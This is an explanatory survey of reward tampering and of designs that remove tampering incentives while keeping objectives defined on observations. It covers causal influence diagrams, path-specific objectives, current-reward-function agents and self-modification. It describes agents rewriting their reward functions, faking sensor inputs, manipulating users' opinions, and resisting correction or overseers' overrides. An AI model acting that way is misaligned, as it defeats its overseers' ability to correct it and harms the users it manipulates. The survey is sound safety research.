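# Removing tampering incentives while keeping objectives defined on observations

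## What tampering is and what it means to define an objective on observations

Reward tampering happens when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its score. Engineers usually tell a learning agent what to do by giving it a score. A physical process produces this score: sensors collect data, a program or a person turns the data into a number, and the number reaches the agent. An agent that can act on the world can often act on this process too. If tampering raises the score more than doing the task properly does, training the agent to get a high score also trains it to tamper.

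One remedy would be to define the objective on the world itself, so that faking a score gains the agent nothing. But the designer would then have to specify facts that the sensors do not show directly, and nobody has a dependable way to do that for a trained system. Some designs therefore keep the objective defined on what the agent or its overseers observe and try to remove the incentive to tamper. Some of these agents evaluate future outcomes with their current reward function. Others are guided by a person's approval of each action, learn from immediate reward alone, or answer questions as an oracle that is scored only when nobody reads the answer.

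### Basic terms

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from one state to the next, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. The state is the full condition of the world, and the observation is whatever part of it reaches the agent. If a robot guards a vault through a camera, the camera image is an observation. Whether a diamond is in the vault is a latent state, a fact about the world that the sensors do not show directly. The history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history.

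The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) write this as a sum in which the reward at step k has weight γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

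*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended task, which is what the designers want done, from the implemented reward function, which is the program or trained model that turns observations into the agent's reward. It does not assume, as standard treatments do, that maximizing the reward amounts to completing the task.

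In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify a related assumption in the standard setup, which they call secure feedback, that the reward the agent observes always equals the true reward. Their counterexample is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets its user addicted to games, its ratings go up without any change to the code, because the user's preferences have become easier to predict and satisfy.

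### Two kinds of tampering, and gaming

Tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward so that the reward stops tracking the intended task. Everitt and colleagues classify it by which part of the process the agent changes. In reward-function tampering, the agent alters the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own update, and installs a reward function that always outputs the maximum. In input tampering, the agent changes the function's inputs. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination.

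Agents also affect their reward process for good reasons, so both definitions need a standard of normal influence. For the reward function, the standard is a set of conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. For the inputs, the standard is an intended range of variation in how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within this range, while holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens would take it outside the range. The definition refers to task-relevant features rather than the whole state because, even in the photograph case, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

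Gaming a reward function is a broader failure than input tampering, and it doesn't require any interference. Suppose a designer wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward while avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to drive in circles. Its sensors are accurate and its reward function is exactly as the designer wrote it, but the designer wrote it badly. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special case of gaming, in which a false input makes the function give an undeserved reward.

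The distinction matters because a solution to one problem may not solve the other. A better reward function fixes the circling robot, but it doesn't stop an agent from replacing that function with another one. A design that removes every incentive to tamper can still leave a bad reward function in place, and agents still exploit such functions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents built on language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small test environments. The agents exploited proxy rewards, and none of the changes tested corrected this, including further reinforcement learning, larger models (up to 14 billion parameters), different prompts and longer histories.

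### The rocks-and-diamonds world

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. It pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. To make tampering possible, they put the reward function on the board. Two tiles hold two weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and the reward at each step is

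reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

Each weight is either −1 or +1, and it flips whenever the agent steps onto its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits the user, the weights take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start out reversed, so the initial function rewards rocks. The designers require that the agent neither bypass the user nor step on the weight tiles.

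| Diamond weight, rock weight | How the agent gets there from the start | Reward for one diamond | Reward for one rock | Reward for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | Does nothing | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | Visits the user | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1, +1 | Steps once on the diamond tile | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| −1, −1 | Steps once on the rock tile | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A standard agent, which maximizes the reward it will observe, sets both weights to +1, then stays away from the user and pushes everything it can into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the intended function would give 0. Each further rock adds 1 to the observed reward and subtracts 1 from the intended reward.

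Visiting the user also changes the reward function, but by design it is not tampering. Nothing in the movement rules distinguishes it from tampering. A description of states, actions and rewards is not enough to determine whether an agent tampers, because the answer also depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function and how they expected it to change. It is still possible to determine whether the agent has a reason to interfere. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event when it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They look for such goals with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables can affect which. The standard agent meets both conditions for flipping a weight. The exception they mention is a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state, since the agent cannot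 increase its reward by changing it.

### The delusion box and the observation-utility maximizer

Two papers from 2011 set out the problem and one answer to it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box is a function that takes each observation from the world and passes a possibly altered observation to the agent. It initially leaves observations unchanged, but at every step the agent writes the box's program as part of its action.

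The first case is an agent whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and which can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box in a world that has one. Trying the box then has an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes perfect reward in worlds without a box. Trying the box is therefore better whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 67% for an agent that would otherwise average 0.5 and about 91% for one that would average 0.9. Doing well without the box only raises the confidence the agent needs, and the agent can gain that confidence by exploring.

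A fixed goal does not prevent tampering if the goal is about observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box when faking the right observations takes fewer steps than bringing them about. If faking them takes three steps and bringing them about takes ten, a probability of 1 in 128 that the box exists is enough. An agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation also uses the box, to give itself predictable observations. An agent that gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its environment does not, because it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from observations it has programmed itself.

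In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) notes that these arguments are stated formally but are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent is too specialized to be a general answer. Both points seem right, but the reasoning for the reward-seeking agent is short enough to check by hand.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed the observation-utility maximizer. This agent has its own utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations, and it receives no reward from outside. It predicts the histories that might follow each action, weights their utilities by probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the designers could give it the function "diamonds minus rocks in the goal area". Flipping a weight tile would then gain it nothing, because its utility no longer depends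 on the tiles.

That deals with a corrupted reward signal but not with the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also computes its own utility from its observations, and it still uses the box. In Dewey's formulation, a history contains actions as well as observations, so a function of the history could in principle penalize every action that programs the box, provided the designer knew which actions those were.

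### When an objective names a hidden fact

The question for all the later designs is whether an agent can have an objective that refers to no latent state and still gain nothing by tampering. An objective refers to a latent state if computing it requires identifying a hidden fact about the world. One practical test is to give an engineer the complete log of a run, with every action, observation and rating in it. The objective refers to no latent state if the engineer can compute the score from the log by a fixed procedure, without first having to find out, for example, whether the diamond was really in the vault.

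*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly sorts agents by whether their utility is defined on environment states, observations, internal states or actions. A slightly different division is more useful for tampering.

Objectives over observations score what the agent observes at a given moment, such as "the camera image shows a diamond". They pass the test easily, but they give the same score to a diamond and to a perfect picture of one. The distinction between observations and latent states disappears when the agent observes the whole world. In the basic rocks-and-diamonds world, for example, the agent sees the whole board, so an objective that counts diamonds doesn't refer to anything hidden. Whether an objective refers to a latent state therefore depends on the sensors as well as on the formula.

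Objectives over histories can use the record of what the agent did, as in "The image shows a diamond, and the log contains no command to move the arm towards the camera." The similar objective "The image shows a diamond, and the arm never touched the camera" refers instead to a latent state, since the arm might have touched the camera without any record in the log.

Human ratings are observations. The log contains the rating an overseer typed, but not the rating the overseer would have typed after seeing inside the vault. In the personal-assistant example, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. That is a fair standard for evaluating the assistant, but the assistant cannot read those preferences directly from any rating.

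Objectives over variables in a world model are the hard case. Hibbard proposes them as a cure for the delusion box and uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he currently sees. His agent first infers a model of its environment from the history, then computes utility from that model's internal states, averaging over the states that the history leaves possible. By the test used here, this objective names a latent state, even though the resulting utility depends only on the history. The agent learns its model after the designer has written the objective, so the designer has to describe the target in advance, perhaps with text or a set of images. Some procedure then has to match that description to a structure in the learned model, and the match identifies a hidden fact.

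Designers who define an objective on the log give up the ability to score two worlds differently when both produce the same log. Everitt and Hutter define the human's utility over sequences of states and the agent's over histories. To compare them, they replace the human's utility with its expected value given the history. Suppose the log leaves a 90% chance that the diamond is in the vault, and that the human's utility is 1 if it is there and 0 if it is gone. The history then has a utility of 0.9, whether or not the diamond is actually there.

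### Why designers avoid naming hidden facts

Designers accept that loss because the alternative depends on a step nobody can carry out reliably. Hibbard concedes that his specifications may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong match would be worse, since the agent would pursue the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues give a more general reason when they discuss agents that try to infer the intended reward function directly. No observation contains that function, so the agent cannot learn from data how its evidence relates to it. The designer has to supply the relation, and any error in it carries into the agent's conclusions. Social statistics have the same problem on a smaller scale. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of recidivism, which officials have to infer from things like rearrests; an agent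 that minimizes rearrests may not reduce reoffending. *The Pointers Problem* treats the general difficulty of saying what in the world a concept points to as the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl and Ward, 2026) proves a limit on getting around this by training a model to report hidden facts. No training strategy that works by feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. A model can learn to give the answers people would judge true instead of the answers it believes, and both habits earn the same feedback as long as people judge correctly. Such training may still often work, and the theorem does not cover methods that look inside the model.

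Work on model internals is somewhat encouraging. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects earlier findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are right, that their hidden states can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading, and that researchers can find truth-related directions in their activations without labelled examples. So a model often contains the knowledge before it reliably expresses it. But an objective built on such a signal needs the signal to keep tracking the truth when nobody can check the answer and the agent is optimizing against it. Accuracy on questions people can already answer does not show that the signal will hold up under those conditions.

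## Reading incentives off a causal influence diagram

Designers who define an agent's objective on the log still need to know whether the agent would gain by tampering. Testing is not enough, because an agent that cannot yet tamper may behave the same as one that has nothing to gain from it. Causal influence diagrams let designers check for this incentive before any training. An analyst draws which variables can affect which, marks what the agent chooses and what its score depends on, and looks for routes from the choice to the score. The analysis requires no knowledge of the agent's internals and assumes only that the agent is capable enough to use the routes that exist.

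### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines it as a causal Bayesian network, in which a separate mechanism sets each variable from the variables that point to it, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. With the symbols of Everitt and colleagues, the parts are:

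| Element | Symbol | Meaning | In the lecture example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision node | Square | What the agent chooses | Lecture online or not |
| Utility node | Diamond | What the agent maximizes | Test results |
| Chance node | Circle | Everything else | Attendance, student illness, number of graduate students, reviews of the lecturer's latest paper |
| Causal arrow | Solid arrow into a chance or utility node | The first variable can affect the second | From the decision to attendance, and from attendance to test results |
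| Information link | Dotted arrow into a decision node | The agent knows the variable when it decides | From the number of graduate students to the decision |

The agent's policy can depend only on variables with an information link to the decision. The lecturer would like to know how many students will be ill but can't know in advance, so illness has an arrow to attendance and no link to the decision. New instruments add information links. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and Ward would draw the telescope as a new link into Galle's decision.

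If a task has many steps, the diagram has a separate set of nodes for each one. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the two weights would have a node at every step, with one arrow coming from the agent's action and another going to the reward. The standard agent gains from tampering through this path.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one diagram represents a whole family of environments, which have the same arrows but can differ in their mechanisms and probabilities. Anything an analyst can prove from the arrows alone therefore holds for every environment in the family.

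### Defining the incentive

The usual example is a system that picks posts for a social media user and gets reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since some are more appealing than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Carey and colleagues use this example to model the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that such a system will change people to make their clicks easier to predict.

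Koen Holtman gives a numerical example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). The system chooses a sequence of five posts and offers them as links, one after another. A user who doesn't click leaves the site. The user clicks a cat post half the time. A first panda post gets a click 40% of the time, but a user who reads it becomes so interested in pandas that they click every later panda post. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so the system shows pandas.

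*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the incentive with a hypothetical. Take an optimal policy and keep the decision it makes, but suppose that one variable, X, had the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes its expected utility:

E[utility, with X as it would be under d | what the agent knows] ≠ E[utility | what the agent knows].

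For every optimal policy, the inequality has to hold with some alternative d in some situation that can arise. In the panda case, X is the user's opinion and d is showing cats. Suppose the system showed pandas to a user whose opinion stayed as the cat posts would have left it. The user would then click each link 40% of the time, and the average number of clicks would fall from 2 to about 0.66. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

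Under an earlier, broader definition, an agent has an incentive on X if it would benefit from being able to set X at will. Carey and colleagues point out that this includes things the agent cannot achieve. For example, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. The newer definition counts only influence that runs through the agent's own decision.

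### The path criterion

When a diagram has a single decision, an analyst can often rule out an instrumental control incentive without any numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves that such a diagram admits this incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of mechanisms and probabilities produces the incentive.

If there is no such path, then either no path leads from the decision to X or no path leads from X to a utility. In the first case, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. In the second, X may change but the utility stays the same. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal, whatever the probabilities. In the lecture example, this rules out the paper reviews and student illness, which affects attendance but which the lecturer cannot influence.

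If there is a path, the proof constructs a case in which the incentive exists. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets 1. If X instead had the value it takes when the decision is 0, the agent would get 0.

In other cases, the same path gives no incentive. If reading about pandas left the user's interest at 40%, the path through opinions would still be in the diagram, but the system would gain nothing by using it. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent. The missing arrows are the assumptions that matter, because wrongly omitting one can make a dangerous design look safe, while adding an unnecessary one can cause a false alarm.

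### Cutting the path through opinions

The path through the user's opinions has two parts, from posts to opinions and from opinions to reward. Designers can't do much about the first, since posts do change what people think. They can remove the second by changing the reward. Carey and colleagues propose to reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still influence opinions, but the changed opinions no longer lead to the utility. In the panda example this is enough to change the decision:

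| What the system gets reward for | Score for five cat posts | Score for five panda posts | What it shows | Path from posts through changed opinions to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.97 | 2.00 | Pandas | Yes |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 0.97 | 0.66 | Cats | No |

The new objective does not refer to any latent state. An engineer with the log could recompute the score by running the click model on the posts again, without needing to know what the user really thinks.

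Whether the cut works depends on how the company builds the click model. If the model learns from people who have already seen many posts, its predictions may include the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one that learns from users who each saw a single post. Holtman replies that posts are not independent in practice, and that using one post per user leaves so little data that the recommendations could get much worse. Regular retraining would also restore the path for a system that optimizes long-term reward, because today's posts would shape the opinions that next month's click model learns from.

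### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this cut into a general method. It divides the environment into a robust part and a delicate part. The delicate part is hard to write a reward for, and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example. The physical implementation of a reward function is another, because designers cannot enforce a penalty for altering it when the alteration may remove the penalty.

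The agent then maximizes only the effect of its action that does not pass through the delicate part. To score a candidate action, the designers

1. choose a default action or policy;
2. predict how the delicate variables would develop under that default;
3. predict the reward from the candidate action, with the delicate variables following their default course.

The score for action a is U(a, Z_ā) up to a constant, where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the values the delicate variables would take over time under ā. The agent's choice of a cannot change Z_ā, so no path runs from the decision through the delicate variables to the score. If the agent has many decisions ahead, the designers fix the policy it expects to follow later, so that there is only one decision to analyse.

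The most principled way to carry out the second step is to simulate a policy the designers trust. If they cannot, they can use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or freeze those variables at their present values. Farquhar and colleagues find that several earlier proposals fit this scheme. For instance, judging the future by the current reward function amounts to freezing it.

The first test is a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed where they were, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it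 takes the short path.

The other test is a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. With path-specific objectives, the users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The preferences still drifted, but even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

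The drift points to an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which is that influence serving no purpose is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable. A reward function on a separate, well-isolated computer may be stable, but the users in the simulation were not.

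The method also requires the designers to know the causal structure and to observe the delicate variables at least in part, which is hard for something like a belief. They need a simulator or further assumptions as well, because experiments cannot in general measure the score over more than one time step. This is because one variable can lie on both a permitted route and a forbidden one. Suppose a post makes someone spend longer on a site, and the extra time raises the reward directly but also changes the person's preferences. The score combines the direct effect of the longer visit with the preferences the person would have after the default visit, and no real user can make both visits at once.

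### No incentive to tamper and a reason not to

An agent with no incentive to tamper is merely indifferent to tampering. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, for example, Dewey's observation-utility maximizer neither gains nor loses by flipping a weight, so it walks over a weight tile if the shortest route to a diamond crosses one. An agent with a reason not to tamper would accept a detour to avoid the tile.

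Designers could penalize any change to the reward function to give the agent a reason not to tamper with it. But this puts the reward function back on a path from the decision to the utility, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on it. Such an incentive can be to preserve a variable as well as to change it, so the agent might resist a legitimate correction. The penalty would also depend on some observation that reveals tampering, and the agent could interfere with that observation instead.

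Because of this difference, researchers renamed the "control incentive" the "instrumental control incentive". *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that the new word separates control that serves the agent's goal from control that arises as a side effect or through a correlation. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the "impact incentive", which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether it is useful to the agent or only a side effect. The predicted-clicks design still has the arrow from posts to opinions. Holtman notes that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them no matter how it chooses a post.

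Armstrong and Gorman argue that these side effects can be as systematic as deliberate manipulation. Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. A new player loses to an opponent with a flashy, expensive mace, which is no better than a cheaper sword. The player comes away with a higher opinion of maces and some knowledge of how to use one. To remove the incentive to manipulate opinions, the company has its matching system predict purchases from the player's original opinion. The system now has to predict what a player with the new knowledge and the old opinion would buy, but its data include no such player. The data are equally consistent with the opinion leading to the purchase and with the knowledge leading to it. A system that has learned that the knowledge leads to the purchase still predicts that showing maces will sell them, so it keeps matching new players with opponents who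 carry maces.

In a reply, Everitt agreed that an agent can influence a variable even without an incentive to do so, but maintained that the criterion correctly identifies the agent's instrumental goals. The theorem holds in the example because the system now has an incentive to influence the player's knowledge instead of the player's opinion, but the player still buys the overpriced mace.

### What the analyst has to supply

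An analyst can read off incentives only for the variables in the diagram. If the recommender diagram leaves out opinions, a single arrow from posts to clicks represents the influence that passes through them. An analyst can still use that diagram to make the same predictions about clicks, but not to find an incentive to change opinions. Similarly, the diagram of the weapons game shows the knowledge route only if it includes a node for knowledge.

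The arrows need evidence, and correlations are not enough, because some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, according to *Incentives from a causal perspective*. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that could, in principle, help to check the arrows. If an agent stays close to optimal under every local change to its environment, then for almost all diagrams that meet the theorem's conditions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters for its utility. The model is exact if the agent is perfectly optimal. The theorem would help less with side effects. In the predicted-clicks design, the user's changed opinions don't influence the utility, so the theorem does not guarantee that anything can be learned about them from the agent's choices.

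The analyst also has to include hidden variables in the diagram, even when the agent's objective is not defined on them. Friedl and Ward give the example of a system that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine, but it has a node in the diagram, with arrows to the measurements it influences. It has no arrow to the utility because the developers cannot base their feedback directly on something they do not observe.

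A user's opinions and the diamond in the vault are both hidden variables. Designers can leave such variables out of the objective, but they must include them in any argument that the agent has no incentive to interfere with them. A path-specific objective sometimes has to include them too, because its score depends on an estimate of the delicate variables. If those variables are hidden, the objective again refers to a latent state, unless the designers replace them with the output of a fixed model, as with the predicted clicks.

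### Several decisions and several agents

The path criterion applies to a single decision, so analysts often go through a longer task one action at a time, treating the agent's later behaviour as given. *MONA* (2025) does this for agents that optimize only immediate reward. Everitt and colleagues add that if a variable can affect the utility only through the agent's own actions, the only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a robot might switch on a light before looking for a diamond to make its camera image more informative.

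Complete criteria are harder to prove for diagrams with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first such criterion for value of information, which concerns what an agent would benefit from observing. The criterion applies to diagrams whose decisions can be optimized one at a time in a suitable order. The paper leaves instrumental control incentives to future work. Carey's thesis takes a step towards a similar result for other diagrams.

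A single-agent diagram represents other people and systems as chance nodes, which suits a sensor better than an overseer who looks more closely when something seems odd. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) illustrates the difference with military deterrence, where a multi-agent diagram also represents the adversary's choices as strategic decisions. It also introduces the causal Bayesian game, which allows for uncertainty about the causal structure. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani build a game from a causal model. Each move is an intervention on the agents' variables, so the authors can trace what a strategy causes.

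*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates a test for strategic reliance between decisions. One decision strategically relies on another if changing only the rule for the second can make an optimal rule for the first no longer optimal. An agent's best policy may rely in this way on its overseer's policy, such as how often the overseer inspects the sensors. For any fixed inspection policy, a missing path still rules out an incentive. But if the overseer learns the agent's policy and changes the inspections in response, the agent's policy influences the inspections in a way that the arrows of a single-agent diagram leave out.

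## Judging the future by the current reward function

An agent can gain by changing its reward function only if the new function will score what happens next. Designers can remove this incentive by making the agent judge plans with the reward function it has when it chooses. The agent still predicts each plan's effects on the world, but a changed reward function no longer affects the plan's score. This method is called current-reward-function optimization, and Everitt and colleagues analysed it with causal influence diagrams.

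### The change of objective

Let Sₜ be the state at time t, Θₜ the reward function in place at that time, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward this function gives to that state. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, Θₜ is the pair of weights. An agent that chooses at time k, in an episode that ends at time m, maximizes the expected value of one of these sums:

- standard objective: R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed from t = k + 1 to m;
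- current-reward-function objective: R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed from t = k + 1 to m.

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on Θ. Suppose the weights are now +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and one plan is to flip the rock weight and then bring in a diamond and a rock. A standard agent predicts a reward of 2 per step from this plan, because both weights will be +1 by then. Under the current weights, that future is worth 0 per step, while bringing in just the diamond is worth 1. The agent would score higher if Θₖ assigned higher rewards, but Θₖ is set before the agent acts, so no action can change it.

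To compute the new objective, the agent has to apply its reward function to states that have not happened yet. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. A standard agent instead receives only a number after each step. They expect most algorithms that plan with a model of the world to be fairly easy to convert, but algorithms without one might be harder.

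Their own test used an agent without a model in an earlier version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the agent can push around a word that determines which objects earn reward. The initial function correctly rewards diamonds, but the board has more rocks. A standard agent learned to push the word and collect rocks. The modified agent learned separate estimates of the future number of rocks and diamonds in the goal area, and it maximized whichever one the current function rewarded. It received less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

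Query access to the reward function is harder to arrange when a person provides the reward. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes an assistant that learns from a file of its user's satisfaction ratings. Before rewriting the file, the assistant would have to ask the user whether that was a good idea, but it cannot ask about every action.

### From Gödel machines to self-modifying agents

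*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function. It makes a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Since the proof uses the current utility function, replacing that function with one that is easier to satisfy does not count as an improvement. The program also has to forgo any real improvement that it cannot prove is one.

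Dewey's observation-utility maximizer applies the same standard without requiring proofs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that a reward-seeking agent will work around each attempt to stop it from corrupting its reward, but that the problem disappears once the agent computes utility for itself.

Such an agent still needs to predict its own later behaviour, which may change if its utility function does. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of handling this. In one example, a chess program that submits its moves as text finds a bug that lets it submit a command to change its own utility function. The command could give every situation the maximum utility of 1.

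| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does about self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place at each later time | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Is indifferent to it |
| Realistic | The current one | The one that will be in place | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic chess program uses the bug. Its expected utility is then 1 at every step, or 1/(1 − γ) in total, and no other plan can beat that. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is 10. Winning at chess no longer matters to the program, although it may still have a reason to stop anyone from changing the reward function back.

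The realistic program predicts that a later version with a constant utility function would play chess badly, and it counts this as a loss. The general proof works the same way. If a new policy would act worse, by the current utility function, after some possible observation, then adopting it lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation some probability. Adopting it therefore cannot be optimal. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The 2016 result is stronger because it covers every optimal policy and does not require the utility function to punish self-modification, but it assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do.

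The ignorant program gains nothing from the bug, but it doesn't expect any harm from it either, so it might damage its own code by accident. The realistic program has a reason to resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. For similar reasons, it may change itself so that it stops learning its goal from people or stops exploring.

Self-modification is now a practical concern. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the software around the model. Later versions inherit these changes, so damage to a test or measurement can persist and accumulate.

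### Two ways to plan when the objective may change

An agent that always uses its current reward function may pursue different goals at different times. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Each action makes sense under the reward function in place at the time, but the sequence is wasteful. This is called time-inconsistency, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by how they deal with it.

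A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent predicts how its reward function may change and how it would then act. It plans backwards, starting with the best last action for each reward function it might have by then. It uses those answers to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. It scores the resulting futures with its current reward function. In 2016 this design was called the realistic agent.

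A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow its current reward function until the end. It picks the best complete plan and takes the first action. At the next step, it plans again with whatever function is then in place. This is simpler to compute, since the agent doesn't have to predict future reward functions, but its forecasts are wrong whenever the function changes.

The TI-considering agent still has a path from its action through the reward function to its score:

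action now → later reward function → later action → later state → score by the current function.

The TI-considering agent can gain by preserving its current reward function, so that its later actions serve its current goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents in general would tend to preserve their goals in this way. The TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, because it assumes that its current reward function will guide its later actions.

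### Three missing arrows

These conclusions depend on assumptions about the world, which Everitt and colleagues express as arrows missing from the diagram.

The reward function must be private, with no arrow from it to any state of the world, so that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function and respond to it. Suppose another company's agent cooperates only with agents whose reward functions look cooperative. An agent could then gain, even as judged by its current reward function, by installing one that looks more cooperative.

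The reward function must also be uninformative about the world. Once the agent knows the present state and its own action, the reward functions so far must not help it predict the next state. The diagram reflects this by having no arrow from the intended reward function to the states. But a user who dislikes rocks may also carry some away. A correction that reveals this dislike would then help the agent predict where the rocks will be, so the agent might tamper with its reward function just to see how the user responds.

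Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the score the current function gives a later state doesn't depend on which reward function is in place by then. No arrow therefore runs from the later function to that score. A penalty for changing the reward function would break this assumption, and it can make an agent resist corrections.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function may still change, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new version is also optimal under the old one. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function. This result requires the function to be private and state-based, but it need not be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it would never observe its future reward functions.

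Preserving a reward function can mean preventing people from changing it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the goal is good. An agent that correctly aims at human welfare has no reason to kill its overseers, but it might still gain by making sure they never override it. According to Clark, this incentive reverses if the agent is uncertain about its goal and expects oversight to correct its mistakes.

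A TI-considering agent is safer if its initial reward function is right, because it protects the function from accidents, but a TI-ignoring agent is safer if the function is wrong, because it is easier to correct. Some other designs aim to let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent either learns the intended reward directly or works out what the function would have been if it had acted differently.

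### Both agents in the rocks-and-diamonds world

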